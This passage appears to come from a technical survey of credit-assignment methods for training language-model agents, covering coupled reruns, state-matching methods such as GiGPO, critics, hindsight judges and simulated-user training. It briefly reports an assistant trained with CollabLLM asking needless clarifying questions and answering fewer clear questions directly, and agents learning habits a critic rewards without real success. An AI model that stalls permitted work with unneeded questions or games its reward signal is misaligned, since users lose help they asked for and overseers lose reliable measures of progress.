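### Sampling a token with reusable random numbers

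Coupled branches reduce the effect of luck after a branch point, which choosing better branch points does not do. They reuse the later random draws from the original episode, which requires sampling tokens in a way that keeps those draws separate from the model's probabilities.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The Gumbel-max method samples from those probabilities in three steps:

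1. For each token v, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and turn it into noise: ξ(v) = −log(−log u).
2. Divide the token's score by the temperature and add the noise.
3. Pick the token with the highest total.

With this noise formula, the method picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. All the randomness comes from the numbers u, which the trainer can save and reuse.

Suppose that after its first query, the agent searches again with probability 0.6 or answers with probability 0.4. For simplicity, each choice is a single token, and its score is the logarithm of its probability. The random numbers are 0.3 for searching and 0.7 for answering, which give noise of −0.19 and 1.03. The table shows what the agent does with the same random numbers if a different first query changes the probabilities.

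| Probability of searching again | Total for searching | Total for answering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (original episode) | −0.70 | 0.11 | Answer |
| 0.65 | −0.62 | −0.02 | Answer |
| 0.90 | −0.29 | −1.27 | Search |

When the probability changes only from 0.60 to 0.65, the agent makes the same choice in the rerun as in the original 95% of the time if the rerun reuses the original random numbers, compared with 53% if it uses fresh ones. When the probability rises to 0.90, the choice changes more often, as it should, because the new query has changed how the agent is likely to behave.

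### Keeping the random numbers aligned

The rerun has to use each random number for the same purpose as the original episode did. The simplest scheme assigns the numbers in order, one set per token, but it fails when the new action has a different length. If the new query is two tokens longer, the first token of the next turn gets the numbers that the original used for the third token of that turn. Every later token is misaligned too, so the rerun no longer holds luck constant.

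*TWICE*, the method that Surio and colleagues developed for search agents, avoids this by keying each set of random numbers to the episode, the turn, the line within the turn and the position within the line. A longer query then doesn't change the numbers in later turns. If one line of the agent's reasoning is longer in the rerun, the numbers line up again at the start of the next line. The new action gets fresh numbers, and only the turns after it reuse the original ones.

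A key must not occur twice in the same episode, because the model would then reuse the same random numbers and its output would no longer follow its own probabilities. Keying the numbers to the last four tokens would realign the two episodes sooner, but it would repeat a key whenever a four-token phrase recurred.

Surio and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter search agent with each scheme. The table gives the average correlation between the original and rerun results and the agent's average accuracy on seven sets of questions.

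| How the trainer assigns random numbers | Correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh numbers for the rerun | 0.02 | 41.2% |
| By token count in the episode | 0.29 | 41.6% |
| By turn and position in the turn | 0.49 | 42.3% |
| By turn, line and position in the line | 0.57 | 42.7% |
| By the last four tokens | 0.61 | 42.4% |

### How much noise coupling removes

If R is the original result and R′ is the rerun's result, the variance of the difference between them is:

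Var(R − R′) = Var(R) + Var(R′) − 2 Cov(R, R′)

If the branches are independent, their covariance is zero, so the variance in the two-query example is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. Rerunning only the broad query many times would shrink the second 0.24 but not the first, which comes from the single original result.

If the luck is perfectly aligned, the narrow query succeeds whenever the broad one does. The difference between their outcomes is then 1 for 20% of pairs and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.2 − 0.2² = 0.16. The worse query never wins a pair, so the trainer fails to rank the two only if every pair ties. The chance of that with n pairs is 0.8ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 14 pairs, compared with about 33 pairs for independent branches.

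The saving is much larger when the actions' success rates are closer. At 51% and 49%, only 2% of perfectly coupled pairs differ. The chance that all n pairs tie is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 149 pairs. Independent sampling would take 1.645² × 0.4998 / 0.02², or about 3,380 pairs. Halving the gap between two actions roughly doubles the number of perfectly coupled pairs needed but quadruples the number of independent ones.

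Real coupling is weaker than this. The average correlation of 0.57 removes 57% of the variance. For decisions with an advantage smaller than 0.05 in either direction, Surio and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.72. With that correlation, ranking the 51% and 49% actions would take about 950 pairs, far fewer than 3,380 but far more than 149. The correlation fell to 0.21 for decisions with an advantage above 0.4 in either direction, but those decisions need few pairs.

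Coupling could also make the estimates worse. If exactly one of the two queries succeeds under any given draws, the variance rises to 0.96, twice that of independent pairs. Surio and colleagues claim that their method never does worse than independent reruns with the same budget, apart from the small overhead of sampling. Their variance formula supports this claim only when the correlation isn't negative, although every correlation they report is positive.

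Coupling doesn't change the average target, whatever its effect on the noise. The original episode's later random numbers are independent of both actions, so a rerun that reuses them is still an ordinary sample of what happens after the new action. The difference between the results therefore averages to the advantage.

### Do independent branches answer a different question?

Surio and colleagues argue that credit assignment is about whether this particular episode would have succeeded with a different action. They say an independent branch doesn't show this, because it mixes the effect of the action with new luck.

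They are right about single episodes. After a failed narrow query, an independent rerun with the broad query succeeds 40% of the time, but a coupled rerun always fails if luck is perfectly aligned.

But the average credit is the same for both kinds of branch, and Surio and colleagues accept in an appendix that only the average matters for policy gradients.

The coupled answer also depends on how the trainer assigns the random numbers. The trainer can number them by token count or key them by turn and line. Both schemes sample exactly from the model's probabilities, but they could give different answers about whether a failed episode would have succeeded with another query. The model's probabilities don't determine which answer is true.

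### The square-root rule

TWICE chooses where to branch by weighing how likely a rerun is to end differently against how much it costs. Let η be the predicted chance that the two results differ and c the cost of the rerun in tokens. The chance of a rerun is:

q = λ × √(η / c)

The trainer keeps q between 0.05 and 1 and sets λ to fit the budget. With inverse-probability weights, a decision adds η / q to the variance of the credit, apart from a term that doesn't depend on q, and adds q × c to the expected number of tokens used. For a given budget, the variance is lowest when one more token would reduce it by the same amount at every decision. That reduction is η / (q² × c), so q must be proportional to the square root of η / c.

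For example, suppose two decisions take the same amount of compute to rerun, one has a 36% chance of a different result and the other 4%, and the trainer has enough compute for 0.8 reruns on average.

| Rule | q for the 36% decision | q for the 4% decision | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 |
| In proportion to η | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Square root | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 |

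Rerunning the more promising decision much more often does no better than rerunning both equally often, because the few reruns of the other decision then carry very large weights.

A small statistical model predicts η from nine features, including the original result, how often the agent solves the question, the entropy of the turn and the type of action. The trainer updates this model as reruns finish. In the experiments, decisions on questions that the agent always or never solved had a 14% to 19% chance of a rerun, compared with 52% to 58% for decisions on questions with mixed results.

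TWICE reduces computation further with two shortcuts. First, the alternative action may repeat the original, in which case it gets zero credit and needs no rerun. Allowing repeats also means that TWICE estimates the ordinary advantage, without the extra factor in CRR. Second, when a different query retrieves the same documents as the original, the outcomes differ only 4.1% of the time, so the trainer continues a quarter of these branches and counts each one four times. The trainer adds each turn's credit to the whole-episode signal from GRPO, and turns without a rerun use only the GRPO signal.

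### Results on seven sets of questions

The evidence for TWICE comes from one October 2026 preprint by the method's developers, and no one has replicated it yet. Surio and colleagues trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to answer questions using up to four searches of a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs and the number of tokens generated per update relative to GRPO. AT²PO is the tree method that SIPO builds on.

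| Method | 3-billion model | 7-billion model | Tokens per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4% | 42.0% | 1.0 |
| GRPO with twice as many episodes | 38.1% | 42.7% | 2.0 |
| CRR (simplified) | 40.3% | 44.3% | 1.7 |
| VinePPO | 40.8% | 44.8% | 3.2 |
| AT²PO | 41.0% | 44.8% | 1.0 |
| TWICE | 42.7% | 46.5% | 1.7 |

With the smaller model, TWICE beat GRPO by 7.1 points on questions that need several searches and by 2.9 points on simpler ones. This fits the idea that separate credit for each turn helps more when there are more turns.

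The version of CRR in this comparison picked decisions at random, whereas the original ranks turns by entropy and type of action. The tested version's 2.4-point deficit on the smaller model therefore reflects both the lack of coupling and a poorer choice of where to branch. Using fresh random numbers in TWICE, with everything else unchanged, lowered its score by 1.5 points, which better measures what coupling adds. Coupling the branches in Tree-GRPO, with no increase in tokens, raised its score by a similar amount, from 40.5% to 41.8%.

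Choosing carefully which decisions to rerun mattered less than coupling but still helped. Giving every decision the same chance of a rerun lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Keeping the square-root rule but dropping the inverse-probability weights lowered it by 0.7 points, which suggests that selection bias can harm training. Scores varied by about 0.3 points between runs of the full method, so the smallest differences in these tests could be due to chance.

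### The audit of 1,036 decisions

Surio and colleagues also measured how often each method's credit had the wrong sign. They stopped training the smaller model halfway and ran it on 400 new questions. For each of 1,036 decisions, they estimated the advantage from 64 reruns starting at the state before the decision and 64 starting at the state after it. They then checked the sign of each method's credit on the 612 decisions with an estimated advantage of at least 0.05 in either direction.

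| Method | Credit with the wrong sign |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.8% |
| CRR (simplified) | 21.7% |
| VinePPO | 18.6% |
| TWICE | 6.9% |

The low figure for TWICE is partly due to ties, which the audit apparently doesn't count as wrong. Among the pairs used in training, TWICE tied 71% of the time and had the wrong sign 7% of the time, leaving 22% with the right sign. CRR tied 48% of the time and had the wrong sign 22% of the time, leaving 30%. CRR therefore had the right sign more often overall, but excluding ties, TWICE was right about 76% of the time and CRR about 58%.

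Coupling can't make a single pair more likely to give the right sign if a coin toss breaks ties, because the chance of the right sign minus the chance of the wrong one always equals the gap in success rates. In the two-query example, an independent pair would be right 36% + 24% = 60% of the time, and a perfectly coupled pair 20% + 40% = 60%. Surio and colleagues found the same in a small artificial search task, where one coupled pair was right 56% of the time and one independent pair 57%. With 16 pairs, the figures were 89% for coupled pairs and 76% for independent ones. Coupling helps because training combines many pairs, and a wrong sign adds noise to the total while a tie doesn't.

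The reference values in the audit are noisy too. When the agent succeeds about half the time, an advantage estimated from 64 reruns on each side has a standard error of about 0.09, which is larger than the 0.05 cut-off, so some of the signs the audit treats as correct must be wrong. This noise affects all the methods, so it probably doesn't explain their order, but it does make the exact percentages uncertain.

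### Unreliable tools and longer episodes

In the main experiments, the same query always retrieved the same passages. To imitate an unreliable search engine, Surio and colleagues replaced each passage, with probability 0.3, by a random one from the top 20 results. They did this separately in the original episode and in the rerun, so the same query could return different passages in the two.

| | Reliable retrieval | Unreliable retrieval |
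|---|---|---|
| Correlation between results | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| GRPO | 37.4% | 36.1% |
| CRR (simplified) | 40.3% | 39.1% |
| TWICE | 42.7% | 40.8% |

TWICE lost more accuracy than the other methods, as we would expect with weaker coupling, but it stayed 1.7 points ahead of CRR. Random errors of this kind are equally likely in the original and the rerun, so they add noise but not bias. A website that changed between the two runs would be a harder case because the rerun would be a different task.

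Coupling also weakens as episodes get longer, because small differences accumulate. Raising the limit from four searches to eight lowered the correlation from 0.57 to 0.50. Surio and colleagues prove that two continuations have at least a 45% chance of staying identical for 400 tokens if their next-token probabilities never differ by more than 0.1 percentage points in total. If the probabilities can differ by one percentage point, this lower bound drops to 0.03%. Coupling often works better than the bound suggests, because two continuations can reach the same result in different words. But the experiments went no further than eight searches, and two runs of a coding agent that works for 50 turns have many more chances to diverge.

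## Estimating effects without rerunning anything

A trainer can't return a live website to last week's state or make a customer forget a conversation. Even when a trainer can restore a state, doing so may take too many resources. CRR lost its lead over GRPO when its reruns took four times the resources the researchers had measured.

The trainer can instead estimate an action's effect from ordinary episodes by comparing those that happened to reach the same state, training a critic to predict results, or judging each action once the result is known. Each approach relies on an assumption that a rerun would have tested, and these assumptions get stronger from the first approach to the last.

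### Comparing visits to the same state

Agents that attempt the same task often pass through the same places, such as a page of search results. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) used this in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* to build GiGPO, which adds credit for each turn to GRPO's whole-episode signal:

1. Run a group of episodes, usually eight, on the same task from the same starting state.
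2. Find every state that occurs more than once, whether in different episodes or at different turns of one episode.
3. For each visit, multiply the episode's result by 0.95 for every turn that remained after the action.
4. Subtract the average of these discounted results over all visits to that state. One version also divides by their standard deviation.
5. Add the difference to the episode's GRPO signal.

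Feng and colleagues illustrate this with two attempts to buy an item from an online shop. In the first, the agent opens the wrong item, goes back to the results page, opens the right item and buys it. In the second, it clicks through to the next page of results and never finds the item. Suppose the purchase comes one turn after the agent opens the right item. The results page then has three visits:

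| Action on the results page | Turns remaining | Discounted result | Step credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right item (first attempt) | 1 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Open the wrong item (first attempt) | 3 | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Go to the next page (second attempt) | – | 0 | −0.60 |

Whole-episode credit would reward both clicks in the first attempt equally, while GiGPO gives more credit to the click on the right item. But it also gives the click on the wrong item +0.25, because the agent later made a better choice. Opening that item only led back to the same page two turns later. With the discount, this detour is worth slightly less than the agent's expected reward from the page, so the click's true advantage is negative.

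GiGPO's step credit therefore removes the effect of events before the state, as branching does, but still includes all the luck that comes after it. That luck averages out over many visits to the state, but most groups contain only a few visits.

### Results in two simulated environments

Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores with up to 50 turns per episode, and WebShop, a simulated shop with more than a million products. The table gives success rates for models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs.

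| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with a critic | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO, dividing by the standard deviation | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| GiGPO, without dividing | 86.1% | 90.2% | 67.4% | 75.2% |

GiGPO beat GRPO by 7 to 14 points, and its extra calculations took about half a second of an update that lasted six minutes.

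These environments suit the method because their states repeat exactly. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the distinct states occurred at least twice in a group of episodes. Some of this repetition came from agents revisiting states within an episode. Early in training, 5.6% of states had 50 or more visits, which eight episodes can produce only if at least one of them visits the state seven or more times. Such an episode strongly influences the average that the trainer compares that episode's actions with. Where no states repeat, the step credit is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO.

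Both parts of the signal seem to matter, since performance fell when Feng and colleagues removed either one. In *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 85.9% of ALFWorld tasks with whole-episode credit alone and 84.6% with step credit alone. Every fixed mixture of the two did better than either alone. Varying the mixture from turn to turn raised the score to 96.9%. Shuffling the same weights among the turns of each episode lowered it to 88.5%, so most of the benefit of varying the mixture came from matching weights to particular turns.

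### States that only look alike

*TAPO* (2026) points out that GiGPO matches states by what the agent observes. Two agents may both read that they have arrived at a sink, even though only one of them is carrying a pot it has already cooled.

Suppose agents have a cooled pot on half of their visits to the sink, and succeed after 90% of those visits. They succeed after 30% of the others. The next action doesn't affect the success rate in either case, but agents go to the stove next 80% of the time when they have a cooled pot and 20% of the time when they don't. Pooling the visits gives a success rate of 78% after going to the stove and 42% after doing something else.

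The false match makes GiGPO's updates noisier but doesn't favour the stove. GiGPO compares each episode's result with the pooled average of 60%, so every action by an agent with a cooled pot gets an average credit of +0.3, ignoring the discount. Equal credit for all the actions in a state cancels out, as it does when GRPO uses a poor baseline.

Averaging the results of matching actions has a more serious problem, because it would give the stove a credit of 0.78 − 0.60 = +0.18 and the alternatives −0.18, whether or not the pot was cool. The average is less noisy than a single result, but training on it would teach agents to go to the stove for no reason.

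*SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages credit in this way. It merges steps from different episodes if the recent history, the action and the resulting state all match, and gives each merged step the average of those episodes' GRPO signals. Steps without a match keep their original signal. A first step that appears in four successes and four failures therefore gets a signal of zero, whereas GRPO alone would reinforce it in the successes and discourage it in the failures.

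Comparing a longer history reduces false matches but also leaves fewer matches overall. When SALT compared only the latest action and observation, it did worse than plain GRPO on ALFWorld. It worked best with the latest two or three action-observation pairs, and with five there were so few matches that it performed much like GRPO. It also did slightly worse than GRPO with groups of four episodes, where few steps could match.

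With the default history of three and groups of eight, SALT raised GRPO's ALFWorld score from 81.8% to 85.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 72.5% to 77.8% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The researchers also tested it on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone apps. States there rarely match word for word, so SALT converts their text to vectors and treats two states as equal if their similarity is above 0.8. The score on the standard tasks rose from 61.5% to 66.2%. For the harder tasks, the paper gives GRPO's score as 36.3% in a table and 30.1% in the text, so SALT's 36.8% could be a gain of 0.5 or 6.7 percentage points.

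Coding agents need even looser matching because two agents almost never produce the same transcript. RTMC (Wang, Zheng and Xu, 2026) summarises each state by the files the agent has opened, roughly which lines it has read, a short code for each edit, and how many tests have passed or failed. It ignores the order of these events. It then credits each action with the difference between the average result for that action and the average result for the state. RTMC can treat two agents that have read the same lines as being in the same state, even if only one has worked out the cause of the bug.

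Even with these summaries, most states had a single visit. The action's average then equals the state's average, and the credit is zero. RTMC avoids this by treating each state as if it had two extra visits with the task's average success rate, p. For a single visit, ignoring discounts and small step rewards, this gives:

credit = R − (R + 2p) / 3 = ⅔ × (R − p)

This is just whole-episode credit multiplied by two-thirds, so in most states RTMC does what GRPO does, only more weakly.

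A 30-billion-parameter model solved 46.8% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified before training, 49.0% after GRPO, and 50.4% after GRPO with small rewards for steps such as testing an edit. After RTMC with similar step rewards, it solved 52.2%, but only 49.7% without the two extra visits. With those visits, RTMC beat GRPO with step rewards by nine problems. This is weak evidence that matching states helped, because the comparison used one training set-up and the best checkpoint for each method.

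### How far to trust a small group

A group with few visits can give misleading credit even when its states match exactly. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) describes two agents in WebShop that both selected the correct flavour of a snack. One bought the snack after 8 turns, while the other wandered through more pages and bought it after 23. On a scale where success earned 10 points, GiGPO gave the same correct click a credit of +3.33 in the first episode and −1.51 in the second. Because GiGPO discounts later rewards, it penalised the second agent's click for the wandering that followed.

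AdaStep multiplies GiGPO's step credit by a weight that depends on how much the choice of action matters in that state:

weight = Var(Q) / Var(R)

The numerator is the variance of the expected result across the agent's possible actions. The denominator is the total variance of the result from that state, including all later randomness. The weight is 1 if the action fully determines the result and 0 if every action is equally good. This weight minimizes the average squared error between the weighted credit and the true advantage.

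In the two-query example, Q is 0.6 or 0.4, so it always differs from V by 0.1 and its variance is 0.01. The result is success half the time, so its variance is 0.25. The weight is therefore 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04, and a success after the narrow query gets a step credit of +0.02 instead of +0.5.

With the exact baseline of 0.5, the average squared error falls from 0.24 to 0.0096. But assigning every step zero credit would give an error of only 0.01, so even with the best weighting, one result provides very little information.

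The weight also shrinks the real effect, lowering the narrow query's average credit from 0.1 to 0.004. The noise falls by the same proportion, so the trainer still needs just as many episodes to rank the two queries. But the weight does change how much step credit counts in each state. Decisions that settle the outcome keep nearly all their step credit, while decisions whose effects are small compared with later luck get their credit mostly from the whole-episode signal.

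The trainer has to estimate the weight from the same few visits. AdaStep does this only if the group contains at least two different actions and at least two results for each. These estimates tend to be too high. If two actions are equally good, the correct weight is 0, but with two results for each action, the estimate averages one-third when the results are not all the same. With four results for each, it averages one-seventh.

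For groups that are too small, the researchers tried weights of 0, 1 and the average of the other groups' weights. A weight of 1 gave the best scores in both ALFWorld and WebShop. This result fits poorly with the theory, because the credit in such small groups is especially noisy.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, AdaStep raised GiGPO's score from 92.7% to 97.7% on ALFWorld and from 77.6% to 82.4% on WebShop. It added about 1% to the time needed to compute credit. In an offline check on 3,666 groups of WebShop visits, its credit had about a third less squared error than GiGPO's when compared with action averages from held-out visits.

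The comparison with GRPO on WebShop is less reliable. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the paper's GRPO scores and standard deviations are identical to those of Feng and colleagues, even though the new experiments allowed 30 turns per episode instead of 15. The GRPO results therefore probably come from that earlier work, while the GiGPO scores differ from the earlier ones and appear to come from new runs.

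### Learning to predict the result

A critic can assign credit in states that never repeat, because it values a new state by its resemblance to the states it was trained on. The trainer has two basic ways to turn its predictions into credit:

credit = R − predicted V(s)

credit = predicted V(s′) − predicted V(s)

Here s′ is the state after the action, as in VinePPO's formula. The first formula uses the critic only as a baseline. An error in its prediction for s affects every action in s equally and cancels out on average, but the credit still includes all the luck that follows the action. The second formula removes that luck by replacing the result with the critic's prediction for s′, so any error in that prediction becomes an error in the credit. PPO usually blends the two.

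Suppose that in the two-query example the critic correctly predicts 0.5 before the query, 0.6 after the narrow query and 0.4 after the broad one. The second formula then gives the narrow query +0.1 and the broad query −0.1, with no noise. If the critic instead predicts 0.5 after both queries, neither gets any credit, and if its errors are slightly larger in the same direction, training will favour the broad query. More episodes help only if they improve the critic.

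The PPO critic that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested often predicted inaccurately and ranked steps from the same state little better than chance. An agent trained on such estimates would tend to stop improving, or learn habits that the critic scores highly but that don't raise the agent's success rate.

Results with critics also vary a lot between studies. On ALFWorld with the same 7-billion-parameter model, PPO scored 43.2% in the AdaStep experiments, 80.4% in Feng and colleagues' and 85.5% in SALT's, while GRPO's scores ranged only from 72.5% to 80.5%. The set-ups differ, so we can't attribute the whole spread to the critics, but one weak PPO baseline is poor evidence against critics in general. In the SALT experiments, PPO beat GRPO combined with SALT by almost 8 points on ALFWorld, but on AppWorld's standard tasks PPO scored 50.8%, against 61.5% for plain GRPO.

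Process advantage verifiers are critics that predict how much a step improves the chance of success under a different policy. Setlur and colleagues, who introduced them in *Rewarding Progress* (2024), call this other policy the prover. The progress made by action a in state s is:

progress = Q(s, a) under the prover − V(s) under the prover

The trainer adds this to the outcome reward. The agent still chooses the actions, and the prover only provides a standard for measuring them.

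A separate policy, or prover, helps when the agent almost always fails. If the agent succeeds 1% of the time after a good query and never after a bad one, its own results would barely distinguish the two. A prover that succeeds 50% of the time after the good query and 20% after the bad one would separate them clearly. But a prover that succeeds 99% of the time after either would not help, because it can recover from the bad query.

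Process advantage verifiers can reward the wrong steps when what helps the prover doesn't help the agent. A prover that is good at sifting long lists of results may do better after the broad query than the narrow one. An agent that can't sift lists would then learn to issue broad queries and fail. During training, progress scores would rise without a matching rise in the success rate. Process advantage verifiers also still require reruns, because the critic learns from continuations by the prover, but these reruns happen at an earlier stage, and one set of continuations can serve many later episodes.

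### Using the result to look back

Hindsight credit assignment begins with the result and asks how strongly it points to a particular action. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed the principle in 2019, using this ratio:

hindsight ratio = P(a | s, what happened later) / π(a | s)

An action gets more credit if it is more common among episodes with the observed outcome than the policy would make it anyway.

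When the outcome is success, the ratio equals Q(s, a) / V(s) by Bayes' rule, as Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *GraphHCA*. Exact success imitation multiplies each action's probability by this same factor. In the two-query example, it is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 for the narrow query and 0.8 for the broad one.

With the ratio, the trainer can use one episode to learn about several actions. Multiplying the 50 successes expected in a hundred episodes by 1.2 gives 60, or a 60% success rate for the narrow query, even though 20 of the 50 successes followed the broad query. But the trainer must already know the ratio. A second model could learn it from earlier episodes, but this would bring back the problem of generalising from similar states.

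Knowing the result doesn't show whether a success was due to the query or to luck. The correct ratio is 1.2 for every success that follows the narrow query in this state, whether or not the query made the difference. If luck is perfectly aligned between the two queries, two-thirds of those successes would also have happened with the broad query, while none would have if luck is opposed. A judge who reads a successful transcript may think the query was obviously decisive, but the text and the result can be the same even when the broad query would also have succeeded.

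Mesnard and colleagues, who gave the example of the football beginner and her excellent teammate, separate an action's effect from luck by letting the baseline depend on later events that reveal how lucky the agent was. Given the state, these events must be independent of the action.

Suppose a website the agent will need is working in half of all episodes, regardless of its first query:

| | Site working | Site down | Average |
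|---|---|---|---|
| Success after the narrow query | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Success after the broad query | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Baseline | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

With the ordinary baseline of 0.5, a success after the narrow query always gets a credit of +0.5. With the baseline that accounts for the website, it gets +0.2 if the site was working and +0.8 if it was down. The narrow query's average credit is still +0.1, but the variance of its credit falls from 0.24 to 0.15, so the trainer needs fewer episodes.

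If the later event depends on the action, adjusting for it removes part of the action's effect from the estimate. Suppose narrow queries always lead to a page that names the director and broad ones never do. A baseline that uses the page will be 0.6 after the narrow query and 0.4 after the broad one, so both will get an average credit of zero. In the most extreme case, the baseline depends on the final result. It will then equal that result, and no action will ever get any credit.

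To enforce the condition, Mesnard and colleagues learn a summary of later events and penalise it for containing information about the action. This will probably be difficult for language model agents, because almost everything they write later responds to what they did earlier. Server logs and a simulated customer's hidden instructions are safer to use, provided the agent's actions can't change them.

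### A language model as the judge

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) introduced HCAPO, which uses the agent's own model to estimate the hindsight ratio. After an episode, the trainer puts the successful outcome in the prompt and has the model score how probable each action is given that outcome. The trainer divides each score by the average score of all the actions in the episode, limits the ratio to a fixed range, and multiplies it by the discounted result. It then subtracts the group's average from this product and adds the difference to the GRPO signal.

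Dividing by the episode's average changes what the ratio measures. Tan and colleagues do it because they consider the policy's own probability of an action intractable. But a model can easily compute the probability of an action it has already written, and HCAPO's update uses such probabilities elsewhere. Suppose the average score in an episode is 0.6, and two of its actions have these probabilities:

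| Action | Without the result | With the result | Change in probability | HCAPO's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine click | 0.9 | 0.9 | × 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Decisive query | 0.1 | 0.3 | × 3.0 | 0.5 |

Knowing the result makes the query three times as probable and doesn't change the probability of the click, yet HCAPO would give the click more credit. It favours actions that look predictable over actions that the result makes more likely. HCAPO ignores negative hindsight signals in successful episodes, so it doesn't penalise the query, but it can still give the click extra credit.

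HCAPO would distort credit even if its ratio were perfect. Harutyunyan and colleagues' formula multiplies the ratio by the average result of all episodes from the state. HCAPO multiplies it by the result of an episode in which the agent took that action, so the action's effect counts twice. Without discounting, the average credit for the two queries would be 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Their order is right, but the gap is 0.4 instead of 0.2.

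The judge's ratios don't help failed episodes, because the result they multiply is zero. The well-aimed query in the failed film episode would get no separate credit, and the GRPO signal would still make it less likely.

HCAPO nevertheless did well in tests. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Tan and colleagues report success rates of 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. Spreading credit over neighbouring turns raised the ALFWorld rate to 96.9%. Feng and colleagues tested two versions of GiGPO with the same model and no judge, and these scored 90% to 91% on ALFWorld and 73% to 75% on WebShop. Zhu and colleagues found that HCAPO's extra pass through the model raised the time for credit assignment to about 10 seconds, the longest of the methods they compared.

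These scores don't show whether the judge identified the actions that mattered. Extra credit for routine steps could also help an agent in household and shopping tasks, where many successful episodes follow the same sequence. A trainer could test this by dividing by the policy's own probability instead of the episode's average. If HCAPO mainly rewards predictability, this change should shrink its lead, and the original version should reduce the variety of the agent's actions faster than the modified one.

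## Estimating effects on people and other agents

Many agents work with a customer, a colleague or another agent, so the effect of their messages depends heavily on how the other party responds. A person can't return to the moment before they read a message, so the trainer never sees how they would have answered a different one. If the other party is a language model, the trainer can usually restart it from an earlier point in its text and send a different message. But when a team of models succeeds, the trainer has to divide the credit between agents as well as between turns.

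The expected result of an action, Q(s, a), also averages over the other party's possible responses. It therefore changes when the users or teammates change, even if the agent's behavior stays the same.

### Crediting a reply with the conversation that follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an assistant by letting a language model play the user. They credited each reply in four steps:

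1. Take a conversation up to the user's latest message and sample a reply.
2. Continue the conversation several times, with GPT-4o-mini writing the user's messages. The simulated user knows the goal, such as the article the user has in mind, but the assistant doesn't.
3. Stop each continuation after at most w further turns and score the whole conversation.
4. Average the scores.

The score for a conversation is:

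score = task result − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's rating

The task result might be the share of tests that the final code passes. The middle term penalises conversations that make the user read and write a lot, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. The last term is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the assistant was.

The average is an estimate of Q for the reply, made with a simulated person instead of a real one and a limit on how far ahead the trainer looks. The trainer turns it into credit by comparing replies to the same message, so that they share the same earlier conversation, as they do when a trainer branches from a saved state. One version of the method trains the model to imitate the reply with the higher average, and another uses DPO to train it on pairs of better and worse replies.

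Wu and colleagues use an example to show how rewards that consider later turns differ from rewards for the next reply alone. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A writes the code immediately but adds steps the user didn't ask for, such as removing common words. Reply B first asks what the user prefers. A judge who rates only how helpful the reply is prefers A. A reward for correct code gives both replies zero, because A's code is wrong and B contains none. But when the trainer looks two or three turns ahead, B scores much higher, because the simulated user answers the questions and the assistant then writes code that passes the tests.

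### Tests with simulated and real users

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks and tested it with simulated users. The table compares two trained versions with the original model and with the same model prompted to ask questions. The document score measures how much the model's document overlaps with the simulated user's target article.

| Assistant | Document score | Code passing tests | Mathematics accuracy |
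|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM, PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| CollabLLM, online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report that the DPO version improved task performance by an average of 18.5% relative to the prompted model, with absolute gains of between 1.8 and 4 points. Ratings of interactivity rose by 46%, but the training reward included a similar rating, so that gain is less surprising.

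A separate comparison on document editing is better evidence about the effect of looking ahead. Its baseline used the same kinds of reward but applied them only to the immediate reply, equivalent to w = 0. Looking one to three turns ahead gave better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity than this baseline. The researchers considered two turns a good compromise between these gains and the computation needed for simulation.

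In a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 201 people wrote a document over at least eight turns with CollabLLM, the original model, or a prompted version of the original model. User satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people finished 10.4% faster than with the original model and 15.6% faster than with the prompted one. On a ten-point scale, 56.9% of CollabLLM users rated their document 9 or higher, compared with 39.3% of the original model's users.

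These results show that training with simulated users can help real users. But the study didn't test an assistant trained on immediate rewards, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from sampling futures.

The training also made the assistant ask for clarification more often when it didn't need to. On questions it hadn't trained on, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, but it gave a direct answer to only 72% of the clear ones, down from 90%. Real users may find needless questions more annoying than a simulated user does.

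### When the simulated user is wrong

Suppose an assistant satisfies a user 50% of the time if it answers immediately. If it asks a question first and the user replies, it succeeds 80% of the time. The simulated user always replies, but half of real users give up instead:

| | Simulated user | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 50% | 50% |
| Ask a question first | 80% | 0.5 × 80% = 40% |
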